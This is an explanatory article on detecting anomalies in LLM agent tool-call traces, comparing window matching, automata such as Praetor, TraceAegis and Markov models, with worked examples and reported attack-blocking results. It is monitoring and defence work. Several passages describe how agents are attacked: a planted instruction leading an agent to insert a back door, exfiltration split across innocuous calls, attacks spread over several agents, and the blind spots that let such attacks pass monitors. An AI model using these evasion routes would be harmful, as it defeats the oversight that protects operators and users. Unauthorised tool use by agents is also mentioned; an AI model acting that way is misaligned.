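# Detecting anomalies in sequences of agent actions when the possible actions are not fixed in advance

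## What is an anomaly in a sequence of agent actions?

Anomaly detection is the branch of statistics and machine learning that finds observations far from normal. Banks use it to detect stolen cards, and network operators to detect intruders. A newer use is monitoring software agents, which are programs that carry out a task by running commands, editing files, querying databases or sending messages. Most are now built on large language models (LLMs). Every run of an agent leaves a log, and an anomaly detector learns from past logs what the agent normally does, then scores each new log by how far it departs from that.

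Classical detectors either compare a new log with stored pieces of earlier logs or compute how probable the new log is under a model of those logs. Both kinds were developed for sequences of actions drawn from a short, fixed list. An LLM agent often has no such list, which causes most of the difficulty.

### What the log contains

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside programs. A tool call is a structured message with the tool's name and its arguments. In the specification's example, the tool is `get_weather` and the argument is the location "New York". The reply contains the weather as text and a flag for whether an error occurred. A logging program adds the time of each message, and the position of each entry in the log gives the order.

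The ordered log of one run is a trace. Here is an invented one, from a coding agent whose task is to repair a date format:

| Time | Action | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | list | folder `src` | `dates.py`, `main.py` |
| 10:02:14 | read | file `dates.py` | 84 lines of code |
| 10:02:40 | edit | file `dates.py`, swap day and month | 1 line changed |
| 10:02:52 | test | suite `test_dates` | 12 passed, 0 failed |
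| 10:03:05 | commit | message "Fix date order" | change saved |

Some logs include the agent's written reasoning. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a trace as the task instruction followed by triples of a thought, an action and an observation. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) instead assumes a monitor that can see tool names, arguments and responses but not the reasoning. Both kinds of log are what *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls semi-structured, because the fields have a regular form but much of their content is free text.

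Strip the trace above to its action names and a short string of symbols remains. Suppose the agent has only these five actions, and that the record of its normal behaviour consists of three runs:

- Run A: list, read, edit, test, commit
- Run B: list, read, edit, test, edit, test, commit
- Run C: list, read, read, edit, test, commit

The suspect run, X, consists of the actions list, read, edit, commit. The agent edited a file and committed the change without testing it. These four runs are small enough to score by hand.

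### Unusual, failed, attacked

The standard definition of an anomaly is statistical and does not depend on whether the behaviour is harmful or successful. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) calls an observation *x* an anomaly if *p*⁺(*x*) ≤ τ, where *p*⁺ is the probability density of normal behaviour and τ is a small threshold.

Run X is unusual next to A, B and C, but it may be fine, for instance if the edit only corrected a spelling mistake in a comment. Run A can be a failure if the agent edits the wrong function, no test covers that function, and the agent commits a useless change after all tests pass. It can also be an attack if someone plants an instruction in a file, and the agent reads it and writes a back door into the code. In both cases the log still shows list, read, edit, test, commit. A detector that scores the sequence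 of action names measures how unusual the run is, so it would give run A the same score whether the run was a success, a failure or an attack.

The literature on agents uses the word more loosely. Liu and colleagues divide anomalies into task failure, inefficiency (the agent finishes, but with needless steps) and unwarranted continuation (the agent carries on when the task is impossible or already done), and they note that these do not always make the task fail. They trained a language model as a detector on 90% of a set of 63,484 traces, half of which contain a deliberately inserted error, and tested it on the other 10%. The detector therefore learns to recognise errors rather than rare behaviour. Needless loops that appeared in half of an agent's runs would be anomalies by Liu and colleagues' definition but normal behaviour by the statistical one. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a review,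 also defines anomalies within a single agent as failures, and lists unauthorised tool use among them.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Skynet*, deliberately use one score for both attacks and ordinary failures. They train only on benign runs (those that did what the user intended) and flag runs that lie far from them. The argument is that both kinds of trouble usually start with a single bad step, and later steps build on it until the whole run departs from the normal pattern. This assumption has to be tested empirically. The method catches attacks that change the structure of a run but misses those that don't, and Zavrak argues that attacks on tool calls mostly alter the content and leave the structure as it was.

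Security researchers had to distinguish rare behaviour from hostile behaviour long before LLM agents existed. *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (Glass-Vanderlan, Iannacone et al., 2018) contrasts anomaly detection with misuse detection, which looks for the signatures of known attacks. Misuse detection raises few false alarms but misses new attacks. Anomaly detection can catch them, but a deviation is only a potential attack, and false alarms are more common. The survey lists two other weaknesses of anomaly detection that apply directly to agents: an attack can go undetected when normal behaviour varies a lot, and an attack already present in the training logs may be treated as normal from then on.

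A low probability also does not show why something is rare. Ruff and colleagues give an example in which the normal data are pictures of cats. A dog is an anomaly in the narrow sense, because it comes from a different source; a cat of a rare breed is an outlier; and a cat of a newly bred kind is a novelty, to which the model of normality should adapt. For an agent, the corresponding cases would be a hijacked run, a legitimate but seldom-needed procedure, and the first run after someone installs a new tool. Ruff and colleagues use one word for all three because the methods for detecting them are essentially the same. An operator still has to distinguish them, since each calls for a different response.

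### Three kinds of oddness

Ruff and colleagues, like most of the field, distinguish point, contextual and collective anomalies.

A point anomaly is a single entry that is odd regardless of the entries around it. For example, a call to `delete` would be a point anomaly if the coding agent had never called it in any past run. *A Taxonomy of Anomalies in Log Data* (Wittkopp, Wiesner and colleagues, 2021) divides point anomalies in logs into those where the message type is odd and those where the type is familiar but one of its attributes is odd. An edit to the system's password file, for instance, is the same type of action as an edit to `dates.py`, but the file being edited is odd.

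A contextual anomaly is an event that is normal in itself but unusual where it occurs. Wittkopp and colleagues give the example of a log in which "Send mail" comes before "Start mail service". Both messages are routine, but they are in the wrong order. Run X also contains a contextual anomaly. All of its actions are familiar, including the commit, but the commit comes straight after an edit, while in runs A, B and C a commit always comes straight after a test.

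*Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (2022) describes a collective anomaly as a group of observations that is abnormal as a whole, although each observation is normal, even in its own context. Suppose the coding agent edits and tests forty times in a row. Every step has a precedent, because run B contains a test after an edit and an edit after a test, but no normal run resembles the whole sequence. Zavrak illustrates an attack of a similar form, in which an agent reads a sensitive file with `read_file` and then sends the contents away with `send_email`, two actions that many agents routinely take. Zhang and colleagues add the case of an attacker who spreads a malicious plan over several agents, so that each step looks acceptable when inspected alone.

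Whether an anomaly is contextual or collective depends on how much context the detector uses. The fortieth edit is ordinary given only the previous action, but plainly out of place given the whole run so far.

These distinctions matter for design because the way a detector is built may make it unable to detect one kind of anomaly. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), which presents a small model for checking agent traces, describes a first attempt that turned each step into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers) and averaged the embeddings over the run. Standard outlier detectors did badly on these averages, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) below 0.70. The paper's explanation is that averaging dilutes the odd step until the run looks like any other. Averaging also discards the order of the steps, so the result is the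 same whether the test came before or after the commit.

A detector's test results also depend on which kinds of anomaly the test data contains. Wittkopp and colleagues examined three public collections of supercomputer logs in which experts had labelled the anomalous messages. For each message type, they computed the share of its occurrences that were anomalous. A share of 1 means that the type alone is enough to identify the anomaly. In two of the collections, Thunderbird and Spirit, more than 99% of anomalies belonged to types with a share of 1, and 226,071 of Thunderbird's 226,287 anomalous messages were of a single type. The third collection, BGL, was more varied, and over 91% of its anomalies also counted as contextual at all but the strictest cut-off, judged by which message types appeared among the ten preceding messages. A detector that ignores order can therefore score very well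 on Thunderbird, but that score would be little evidence of how it would do on run X.

### Scores, thresholds and measures

A detector maps each trace to a number, the score, and flags the trace when the score exceeds a threshold. (Some methods compute similarity to normal behaviour instead, and flag low values.) Zhang and colleagues write the design problem out in full. Let *S* be the scoring function, η the threshold and ε the false-positive budget, that is, the share of normal runs that the operator is willing to see flagged. The aim is to choose *S* and η so as to

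minimise P(*S* ≤ η) over anomalous runs, subject to P(*S* > η) ≤ ε over normal runs.

The training data contains no anomalous runs, so only the constraint can guide the choice of threshold. Zhang and colleagues score the benign training runs and set η at the 1 − ε quantile of those scores. With 1,000 such runs and a budget of 1%, about 10 score above η. This guarantees the budget only for runs the model has already learned from. The share of new normal runs above η will stay within the budget only if they resemble the training runs.

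The examples below for recall, precision and false-positive rate assume 1,000 traces, of which 20 are anomalous, and a detector that flags 50 traces, including 15 of the anomalous ones. The examples for the two "area" measures use two anomalous traces with scores 8 and 4, and four normal traces with scores 9, 3, 2 and 1.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | How far a trace departs from normal | A trace gets 7.2 |
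| Threshold | The score above which the detector flags a trace | At a threshold of 6, the trace with 7.2 raises an alarm |
| Recall | Share of true anomalies that the detector flags | 15 of 20, or 75% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are true anomalies | 15 of 50, or 30% |
| False-positive rate | Share of normal cases that the detector flags | 35 of 980, or 3.6% |
| AUROC | Probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case | The anomaly wins 6 of 8 pairings: 0.75 |
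| AUPRC | Area under the curve of precision against recall | Going down the ranking, precision is 1/2 at one anomaly and 2/3 at the other; the average is 0.58 |

AUROC and AUPRC need no threshold because they are calculated from the whole ranking. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The chance level for AUPRC is the share of anomalies in the data, here 2 of 6, or 0.33, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without knowing that share. In RAS-Eval, the main dataset in Zavrak's study, 3,797 of 4,402 sessions contain an attack, so random guessing on the full set would give an AUPRC of about 0.86. In live traffic, anomalies tend to be so rare that even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

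### Fixed and open vocabularies

For decades, detectors of this kind typically analyzed system calls, which are requests from a program to the core of the operating system, for instance to open a file or start a process. A detector's action vocabulary is the set of distinct action symbols it can represent, and for system calls it is small. An unmodified Linux 5.13 kernel provides 357 system calls, according to *SFIP* (2022), a paper on restricting which calls a program may make. Individual programs need fewer, and the same paper cites counts of 105 for the web server nginx and 63 for the video tool ffmpeg. The list changes over time. For example, Linux 5.5 removed `_sysctl` and 5.14 added `memfd_secret`, according to the Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* page. But the changes come a few at a time, with a published version number, so a detector's owner can retrain when they occur.

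*Sequence Covering for Efficient Host-Based Intrusion Detection* (Marteau, 2017) treats a trace as a string over a finite alphabet of just over 300 symbols. Even with a finite alphabet, Marteau counts its size among the difficulties, because the number of possible subsequences grows exponentially with their length.

An agent's vocabulary is open partly because new tool names can appear at any time. Under MCP, a server's tools may change over time, and an operator can connect more servers. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counted 177,436 public tools on 19,388 MCP servers, all published between November 2024 and February 2026. Agents also increasingly help to write the tools, and the share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Test data for detectors already reflect some of this variety. Of the datasets that Zavrak used, RAS-Eval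 has 34 tools, while ATBench has 2,084 tools for 999 sessions.

Even if the tool names never changed, the vocabulary would still be open, because a shell tool accepts any command as an argument and a code interpreter accepts any program. With 95 printable characters, there are more than 10³⁹ possible strings of just 20 characters. General-purpose tools like these, among which Stein also includes web browser control, made up 14% of the tools in the count but 45% of the downloads. Downloads record installations, which are only a rough guide to how often agents call a tool.

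System calls also have free-form arguments. For example, the call that opens a file takes a path, and there is no list of all possible paths. Detectors could often ignore the arguments because the name of a system call already narrows down what the program did, but the name of a shell tool says almost nothing about what the agent did. If the coding agent did all its work through a shell tool, run A would be recorded as shell, shell, shell, shell, shell, and run X would be the same sequence with one fewer call.

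## How does template matching decide that a sequence is abnormal?

A template matcher stores short patterns from normal traces and raises an alarm when a new trace contains patterns it has not stored. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) applied this idea to Unix programs that run with administrator rights in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*. They recorded the names and order of the system calls, but not their arguments or timing. A complete run of such a program will probably contain a sequence of calls that nobody has recorded before. But the order varies little over a few calls, because the calls are at fixed places in code that doesn't change.

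### From pairs to windows

The 1996 method stores pairs of calls. For each call, it records which calls came one place later, which came two places later, and so on up to a chosen distance. In the coding agent's runs A, B and C, a commit never comes directly after an edit or two places after a read. Run X contains both of these pairs, so with a distance of two, 2 of its 5 pairs are mismatches.

The same group went on to develop stide (short for "sequence time-delay embedding"), which stores whole windows instead of pairs. This is stricter, because the pairs inside a window may all be familiar from different normal runs even if the window itself is new. Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, describe the procedure:

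1. Choose a window length k.
2. Slide a window of that length along every normal trace, one action at a time, and store each distinct window.
3. Slide a window of the same length along the new trace. A window scores 0 if the store contains an identical one and 1 if it does not.
4. Add up the scores, either over the whole trace or over a recent stretch of it.

With k = 3, runs A, B and C contain 12 windows, of which 7 are distinct:

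| Stored window | Occurrences | Found in |
|---|---|---|
| list, read, edit | 2 | A, B |
| list, read, read | 1 | C |
| read, read, edit | 1 | C |
| read, edit, test | 3 | A, B, C |
| edit, test, edit | 1 | B |
| test, edit, test | 1 | B |
| edit, test, commit | 3 | A, B, C |

Run X has two windows, "list, read, edit" and "read, edit, commit". The store contains the first but not the second, so run X has 1 mismatch out of 2.

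The choice in step 4 makes a large difference for long traces. Suppose a trace has 1,000 windows and 10 consecutive ones are mismatches. That is 1% of the whole trace, which could easily be below the alarm threshold. Stide can instead count mismatches within a "locality frame", for example the latest 20 windows, where the same 10 mismatches make up half. The frame also lets the detector raise an alarm while the agent is still running.

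Forrest and colleagues tried the pair method on sendmail, a program that delivers mail. They wrote 112 artificial messages to exercise as many normal variations as they could think of, and these produced over 1.5 million system calls. Almost every pattern in the store appeared within the first 3,000 calls. They estimated that the store covered only about 0.00005% of all possible patterns of six calls. This small share matters because a store containing every possible pattern could never raise an alarm.

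With windows of six calls, other ordinary programs differed clearly from sendmail, with mismatch rates from 4.8% for a web server to 32.1% for one form of the command that lists files. Successful intrusions deviated less, at 0.3% to 4.2%, including one attack on a printing program that had its own store. The mismatch rate did not rank events by how dangerous they were. A mail-forwarding loop, which is a configuration error, not an attack, scored 1.8%, six times as high as the lowest-scoring intrusion.

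Forrest and colleagues called these results preliminary, and the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms in daily use. Normal sendmail scored zero because they compared it with a store built from the same set of messages. They had not yet tested the method on a mail server with real users.

### A threshold for rare windows

Stide gives a window a score of 0 whether it occurred once in the training logs or a million times. T-stide, a variant from Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter's 1999 comparison of stide with other models, adds a frequency threshold. It counts a window as a mismatch if the window is missing from the store or made up less than a chosen share of the training windows.

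In the running example, four of the seven stored windows occurred only once, so each accounts for 8.3% of the 12 windows. With a threshold of 10%, all four would count as mismatches. Run C, one of the normal runs, would then have 2 mismatches out of 4, the same proportion as run X. Twelve windows are far too few for such a threshold, and real logs allow a much lower one. But the difficulty remains with more data, because harmless windows can be rare too.

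### Why the window length matters

The New Mexico group later found that stide needed a window of at least six calls to detect an anomaly in every intrusion in their data. Nobody knew why, and other researchers had found that two calls were enough on their own data. Tan and Maxion explained the six-call minimum with the concept of a minimal foreign sequence.

A foreign sequence is one that never occurs in the training traces. It is minimal if every shorter stretch inside it occurs in them. Run X contains the minimal foreign sequence "edit, commit", so a window of two actions would have been enough to detect the run.

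Suppose the agent lists and reads once, then alternates between editing and testing until it has done each forty times, and then commits. With k = 3, the trace has 81 windows. The store contains all of them, so the score is zero. The shortest foreign sequence in this trace is "test, edit, test, edit", which has length 4. There are 38 mismatches among the 80 windows when k = 4.

Let m be the length of the shortest minimal foreign sequence in a trace. If k is smaller than m, every window of the trace is in the store, so stide reports nothing. Adding up scores over a longer or shorter stretch doesn't help, because every score is zero. If k is at least m and the trace has at least k actions, some window contains the foreign sequence and counts as a mismatch.

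Tan and Maxion tested the rule on artificial data. They generated a training stream of one million symbols from an alphabet of eight, and most of it repeated the same cycle. They inserted minimal foreign sequences of lengths 2 to 9, one at a time, into test streams that contained only that cycle. They then ran stide with windows of 2 to 15. Stide detected a sequence exactly when the window was at least as long as the sequence.

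Tan and Maxion also found that the window length of six came from a single trace of an attack on sendmail, in which the only minimal foreign sequence was the six calls "fork, connect, close, close, connect, open". Every other intrusive sendmail trace they list contained a minimal foreign sequence of length 2. They add that nobody had shown that the attack caused the six-call sequence. It may have been foreign only because the training data was incomplete, in which case the window length came from a false alarm.

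The result also means that normal traces alone are not enough to choose the right window length, since they contain no foreign sequences. Choosing a very long window does not solve this, because it can cause more false alarms. According to Tan and Maxion, an overlong window takes more computing power but does not reduce detection accuracy, which is right only for detecting intrusions. With k = 4, the coding agent would trigger an alarm by editing and testing three times before a commit, which is not a suspicious thing to do. There are more possible sequences at longer window lengths, so the store needs more normal traces before it contains the harmless ones.

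### A store in the form of an automaton

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) applies the same principle to LLM agents and adds limits on tool-call arguments. Its system, Praetor, sits between an agent and its tools and can block a call before the tool receives it, whereas Stide scores calls that a program has already made.

Praetor converts logs of benign tool calls into a deterministic finite automaton. The automaton is a finite set of states connected by labelled arrows, with at most one arrow per label leaving each state. It starts in a fixed state and, for each new symbol, follows the arrow with the matching label. If no arrow matches, it rejects the sequence.

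In Praetor, the labels are tool names, and a state is the latest tool and up to three tools before it. After "list, read, edit", the coding agent is in the state "edit, preceded by list and read". Runs A and B both continued from this state with a test, so the only arrow out of it is labeled "test". When the agent tries to commit from this state in run X, Praetor finds no arrow labeled "commit" and blocks the call.

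Each arrow joins two overlapping states, so except near the start of a trace, it represents five consecutive tool names. Apart from the argument checks and some pruning, the automaton therefore accepts nearly the same traces as stide with k = 5. Unlike stide, it also checks how a trace begins. Run X has only four actions, too few for a window of length five, but the automaton follows it from the first call.

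Each arrow also carries a guard, a condition on the arguments that Praetor learns from the calls that followed the same arrow in the benign logs:

- For a number, the guard accepts the observed range, with each end widened by 5% of its value. If past refunds ran from 20 to 200 dollars, it accepts anything from 19 to 210.
- For a category, it accepts only values that occurred in the logs.
- For free text, it computes an embedding of each past value and takes the average. It accepts a new text whose distance from this average is no greater than that of the farthest past value, plus a margin of 0.05.
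- For arguments whose names mark them as sensitive, such as file paths, it requires an exact match with a past value.

The transition function δ(*s*, *t*, *p*) takes the current state *s*, the tool *t* and the arguments *p*. It gives the next state if *s* has an arrow labelled *t* and *p* satisfies the arrow's guard. Otherwise it is undefined. To check a call, Praetor looks up the arrow in a table and tests the guard. If both succeed, it forwards the call and moves to the next state. If either fails, it blocks and logs the call and stays in the current state, so that the agent can try something else. Praetor always blocks calls to a tool that never appeared in the benign logs, because no state has an arrow for it.

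Praetor also removes states with fewer than three recorded outgoing steps, because guards based on so few examples are unreliable. Taken literally, this rule would delete the last call of every workflow, since nothing follows it, and then the call before it, which would then be last. The actual program presumably treats final calls differently.

### How well the automaton blocks attacks

Dang tested Praetor on Agent Security Bench, a collection of agent scenarios and attacks, making 1,000 attempts at each of five types of attack in each scenario. In the three scenarios with structured workflows (customer service, operating-system automation and database administration), attacks succeeded 79.0% of the time without protection and 2.2% of the time with Praetor. They succeeded 12.8% of the time with Aegis, a scanner that mostly examines each call in isolation. The Aegis figure comes from Dang's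 test; Aegis's developers reported blocking nearly everything on their own test suite.

Praetor's advantage over Aegis comes mainly from attacks whose steps make sense only in combination. Aegis failed to stop 35.0% of attempts to move data out over several calls, while Praetor stopped all 3,000. When the malicious instruction came directly in the user's request, each system let through 2.0% of attempts.

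A list of permitted tools would have blocked some of the multi-step attacks without any check on the order of calls. In the customer-service scenario, 42% of the multi-step attacks failed because they ended with a tool that never appeared in the benign logs. The share was 28% in database administration and 15% in operating-system automation, where the agent had 45 tools and checking the order of calls stopped most of the attacks.

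The other two scenarios are less structured. Attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time against an agent that plans travel and 12.6% against one that does research, which brings the average over all five scenarios to 5.6%. According to Dang, these agents branch unpredictably, so their benign logs contain many more sequences, and the automaton has to permit them all. An attack can then follow any of these additional sequences too. Built from 500 traces each, the automaton for customer service had 620 arrows, the one for travel planning had 1,210 and the one for research had 1,650.

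Dang gives no Aegis results for the travel and research scenarios, so the fair comparison is Praetor's 2.2% against Aegis's 12.8%. There is no Aegis figure to compare with Praetor's 5.6%. On the research agent, Praetor did about as badly as Aegis did on the structured workflows. Dang concludes that Praetor suits agents with a narrow task and a stable set of tools, and recommends combining it with a scanner for other agents.

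Praetor made 2 of 100 held-out benign tasks fail by blocking a call they needed. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for this 2.0% failure rate runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. Most of the blocked calls belonged to rare sequences of tools, and the rest had slightly unusual arguments. Increasing the training set from 500 traces to 5,000 reduced the failure rate to 0.2%, while attack success rose only to 2.6%. The benign traces came from a separate dataset, ToolBench, so some of the difference between normal and hostile traces may come from the datasets themselves.

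The effect of context length agrees with Tan and Maxion's rule. Dang built more attacks in which each call was valid in isolation. All of them succeeded when a state included only one earlier tool, 45% succeeded with two, and none succeeded with three. But long windows also have a drawback that Tan and Maxion left out. The share of benign tasks that failed rose to 3.2% with four earlier tools and 7.1% with five, because many legitimate contexts became so rare that they were pruned.

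### Templates that ignore harmless changes of order

Windows and automata treat every change of order as a difference, even when the order doesn't matter. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem using the example of an agent that directs patients to clinic departments. The agent fetches a list of symptom keywords, uses a tool to find suitable departments, and then fetches a checklist from each one. A patient with ankle pain and low mood needs orthopaedics and psychiatry, in either order. With 18 departments, there are 306 ordered pairs, and a window store would need to contain every one.

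TraceAegis first assigns every tool a level, based on the earliest position at which it occurs in normal traces, and adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all traces. In the clinic, the keyword tool is at the top, the recommendation tool is below it, and the 18 department tools share the level below that. It then splits each trace into "execution units" with one tool from each level. The patient's trace becomes two units:

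- keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics
- keywords, recommendation, psychiatry

Eighteen such units cover every combination of departments. A new trace passes the structural check if all its units have occurred before. Even a trace that sent one patient to all 18 departments would pass, so splitting traces into units reduces the ability to detect collective anomalies.

A second check tests whether the meaning of a trace fits stored rules. During training, a language model examines the arguments and results in each unit and writes a rule, for example that knee pain leads to orthopaedics. It then merges the rules of units that use the same tools, so that knee pain and arm pain become two accepted reasons for the same referral. To check a new trace, a language model judges whether its conditions match the stored ones. If the agent sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist,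 the trace passes the structural check but fails this one.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent they collected 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces had calls in an unfamiliar order, and the other half had a familiar order but the wrong content. As a baseline, they asked the same language models to find the anomalies without the learned rules.

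With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis reached an F1 score of 0.965 on the clinic data and 0.932 on the purchasing data, compared with 0.850 and 0.842 for DeepSeek-V3 alone. In purchasing, it detected all 150 traces with an unfamiliar order of actions with each of five models. Its detection of traces with the wrong content depended heavily on the model. It detected 130 of 150 with DeepSeek-V3, but only 64 with the smaller Gemma-3-27B.

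Splitting traces into units contributed more than the rules about meaning. Without splitting, the clinic score with DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.965 to 0.756, because the language model merged visits to several departments into one muddled rule. The score fell only to 0.908 without the rules about meaning.

The published precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with a test set that has equal numbers of normal and abnormal traces. They imply false alarms on about 10 of 300 normal clinic traces (3%) and 21 of 300 normal purchasing traces (7%). If only 1 purchasing trace in 100 were abnormal, then at a 7% false-positive rate, roughly one alarm in eight would be correct.

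Liu and colleagues also applied TraceAegis at a technology company to an agent that searches code for security flaws. The company's testers inserted 140 anomalies into the agent's sequence of steps, such as writing the final report before checking the findings in a running program. TraceAegis detected 132 of them, or 94.3%. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for this trial. The agent followed a fixed pattern of five stages, which is about the easiest case for a template.

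### Exact reasons without degrees of rarity

Template matching takes little computing time. The 1996 method's running time grows linearly with the length of the trace, and Forrest and colleagues' program processed about 1,250 system calls a second on the computers of the time. Praetor adds a median of 2.2 milliseconds per call, most of it spent computing embeddings of text arguments. Its delay was nearly the same for agents with 10 tools and agents with 500, while Aegis's rose from 8.2 to 65 milliseconds.

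A template alarm also comes with an exact reason. For run X, stide can report that "read, edit, commit" occurs in no normal run, and Praetor can report that the agent tried to commit at a point where every earlier run had tested. An operator can check either reason against the logs and add the missing pattern to the store if it is harmless. TraceAegis gives equally exact reasons for its structural alarms, but its reasons for alarms about meaning come from a language model's judgement.

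Template matching is limited because a window either matches or does not. "Read, edit, commit" is a small departure from a common routine, and "commit, list, commit" resembles nothing the coding agent has done, yet stide scores each as one mismatch. The percentage of mismatches in a trace reflects how many windows are unfamiliar, but not how improbable each one is. The threshold in t-stide and the pruning in Praetor only change the rarest patterns from matches to mismatches.

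A second experiment by Tan and Maxion shows how little stide depends on frequency. They prepared eleven pairs of training and test streams, ranging from almost perfectly regular to completely random, and inserted one unknown symbol into each test stream. Stide detected the symbol in every test stream and raised no false alarms.

Stide also fails on long foreign sequences because it ignores how often pieces occur in training. Tan and Maxion built their artificial sequences from pieces that occurred in training, but rarely. Stide treated those pieces as normal whenever its window was too short to contain the whole sequence. Tan and Maxion ran a second detector on the same streams, which estimates the probability of each symbol from the symbols just before it. It detected every inserted sequence at every window length from 2 to 15. The use of rare pieces favoured this detector by design, and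 it would have found a foreign sequence made of common pieces harder to detect.

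## How does a probabilistic model score a sequence?

A probabilistic sequence model gives each action a probability in the light of the actions before it. It can therefore grade how far a trace departs from routine, where a window store only counts mismatches. The chain rule of probability combines the step probabilities into one for the whole trace:

P(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₜ) = P(*x*₁) × P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

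The bar means "given". The rule holds exactly for any sequence, and the models below differ in how they estimate the factors.

A product of many numbers below 1 soon becomes too small to compute with, so detectors usually work with logarithms. The surprisal of an action is −log₂ of the probability the model assigned to it, measured in bits. An action with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit, as *How to read probability distributions as statements about process* (2014) explains. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the surprisals of the steps add up to the surprisal of the trace. According to *Anomaly detection using surprisals* (2026), Tribus coined the term in 1961, and statisticians also call it the log score.

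### Counting what follows what

A Markov model assumes that the next action depends only on the last few actions, or only on the latest one if the model is first-order. Language researchers call this an n-gram model. To estimate the probability that action *b* follows action *a*, a first-order model divides the number of times *b* came right after *a* in the training traces by the number of times any action did.

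In runs A, B and C, a test followed all four edits. The estimate for a commit after an edit is therefore 0 out of 4, and its surprisal is infinite. One such step would give the whole trace a probability of zero, however ordinary the rest was. Smoothing avoids this by reserving some probability for steps that never occurred. The simplest version adds one to every count:

P(*b* | *a*) = (N(*a*, *b*) + 1) / (N(*a*) + V)

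N(*a*, *b*) is the number of times *b* followed *a*, N(*a*) is the number of times anything followed *a*, and V is the number of symbols. Here V is 6 because the coding agent has five actions and there is one slot for "unknown".

| Latest action | Next action | Times in A, B and C | Smoothed probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| list | read | 3 of 3 | 4/9 | 1.17 |
| read | edit | 3 of 4 | 4/10 | 1.32 |
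| read | read | 1 of 4 | 2/10 | 2.32 |
| edit | test | 4 of 4 | 5/10 | 1.00 |
| edit | commit | 0 of 4 | 1/10 | 3.32 |
| test | commit | 3 of 4 | 4/10 | 1.32 |
| test | edit | 1 of 4 | 2/10 | 2.32 |

All the runs begin with "list", so the calculation can start at the second action. Run X scores 1.17 + 1.32 + 3.32 = 5.81 bits over three steps, a mean of 1.94. Run A scores 1.17 + 1.32 + 1.00 + 1.32 = 4.81 bits over four steps, a mean of 1.20. Raising 2 to the power of the mean gives the perplexity, which *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes as a standard quality measure for language models. Run X has a perplexity of 3.8, which means its actions are on average as surprising as a choice among 3.8 equally likely actions. Run A has a perplexity of 2.3.

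The gap is small because three runs are little evidence. The formula adds six imaginary observations to the four real ones after an edit, so even a step that followed every edit gets a probability of only one half. If the log contained each of the three runs a hundred times, a commit after an edit would have a probability of 1/406 and a score of 8.67 bits, and a test after an edit would score only 0.02 bits.

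A model with a longer memory needs much more data. A second-order model over the 357 Linux system calls has 127,449 possible pairs to condition on, and most of them will occur rarely or never. If a pair occurred only once, the unsmoothed estimate gives probability 1 to whatever followed it. One remedy is the probabilistic suffix tree, which drops contexts that are too rare and conditions each action on the longest run of recent actions that is still in the tree. Chandola, Mithal and Kumar include it among the methods they compare in *A Reference Based Analysis Framework for Understanding Anomaly Detection Techniques*.

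Shortening the context can also hide an anomaly. If the tree had dropped "edit" as too rare, it would score run X's commit by the overall frequency of commits, which is 3 of the 18 recorded actions, and the step would look fairly ordinary.

### Where Markov models and window matching agree

A Markov model flags the same windows as stide, the window matcher, if it uses no smoothing and raises an alarm only when a probability is exactly zero. For windows of length k, the model conditions on the previous k − 1 actions. It estimates the probability of the latest action as the count of the whole window divided by the count of its first k − 1 actions.

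If the window occurred in training, the estimate is above zero and stide finds a match. If the first k − 1 actions occurred but were never followed by the last one, the estimate is zero and stide finds a mismatch. If even those k − 1 actions never occurred as a sequence, the estimate is 0/0, which is undefined, so the designer has to choose a convention. Chandola and colleagues compare FSA, which skips such windows, with their variant FSAz, which gives them a low score such as zero. With the FSAz convention, the estimate and stide agree on every window.

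The convention matters when a trace contains several unfamiliar windows in a row. Suppose the coding agent performs list, read, edit, commit, test, commit. With k = 3, stide and FSAz count three mismatches in four windows. FSA counts only "read, edit, commit", because the pairs that begin the other two, "edit, commit" and "commit, test", never occurred in training, so there is no data on which action follows them.

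The two families therefore treat rare or unseen patterns differently. Stide scored the windows "read, edit, commit" and "commit, list, commit" as equally odd. The smoothed first-order model gives the two steps inside the first window a total of 4.64 bits and the two inside the second a total of 5.75 bits. The second total is higher because both steps in that window are new.

A window store can also grade rarity if it keeps counts. In their version of t-stide, Chandola and colleagues compute each window's share of all training windows and average the logarithms, using one in a million (19.9 bits) in place of zero. A window can be rare by this measure even when its last action is predictable. "Test, edit, test" makes up only 1 of the 12 training windows, but the only action that follows "test, edit" in training is another test, so the last action has an unsmoothed probability of 1. The conditional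 model penalizes the unusual move from testing back to editing once, while the window model penalizes it in every window that contains it.

### Hidden states

A hidden Markov model (HMM) assumes that the agent is always in one of a few states that the log doesn't show. The agent moves from state *i* to state *j* with probability *a*ᵢⱼ, and in state *j* it performs action *x* with probability *b*ⱼ(*x*). Since nobody sees the states, the model has to add up the probabilities of every path of states that could have produced the trace. The number of paths grows exponentially with length, but the forward recursion avoids listing them. Let αₜ(*j*) be the probability that the model produces the first *t* actions and ends in state *j*. Then, if π*ⱼ* is the probability of starting in state *j*:

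α₁(*j*) = π*ⱼ* *b*ⱼ(*x*₁)

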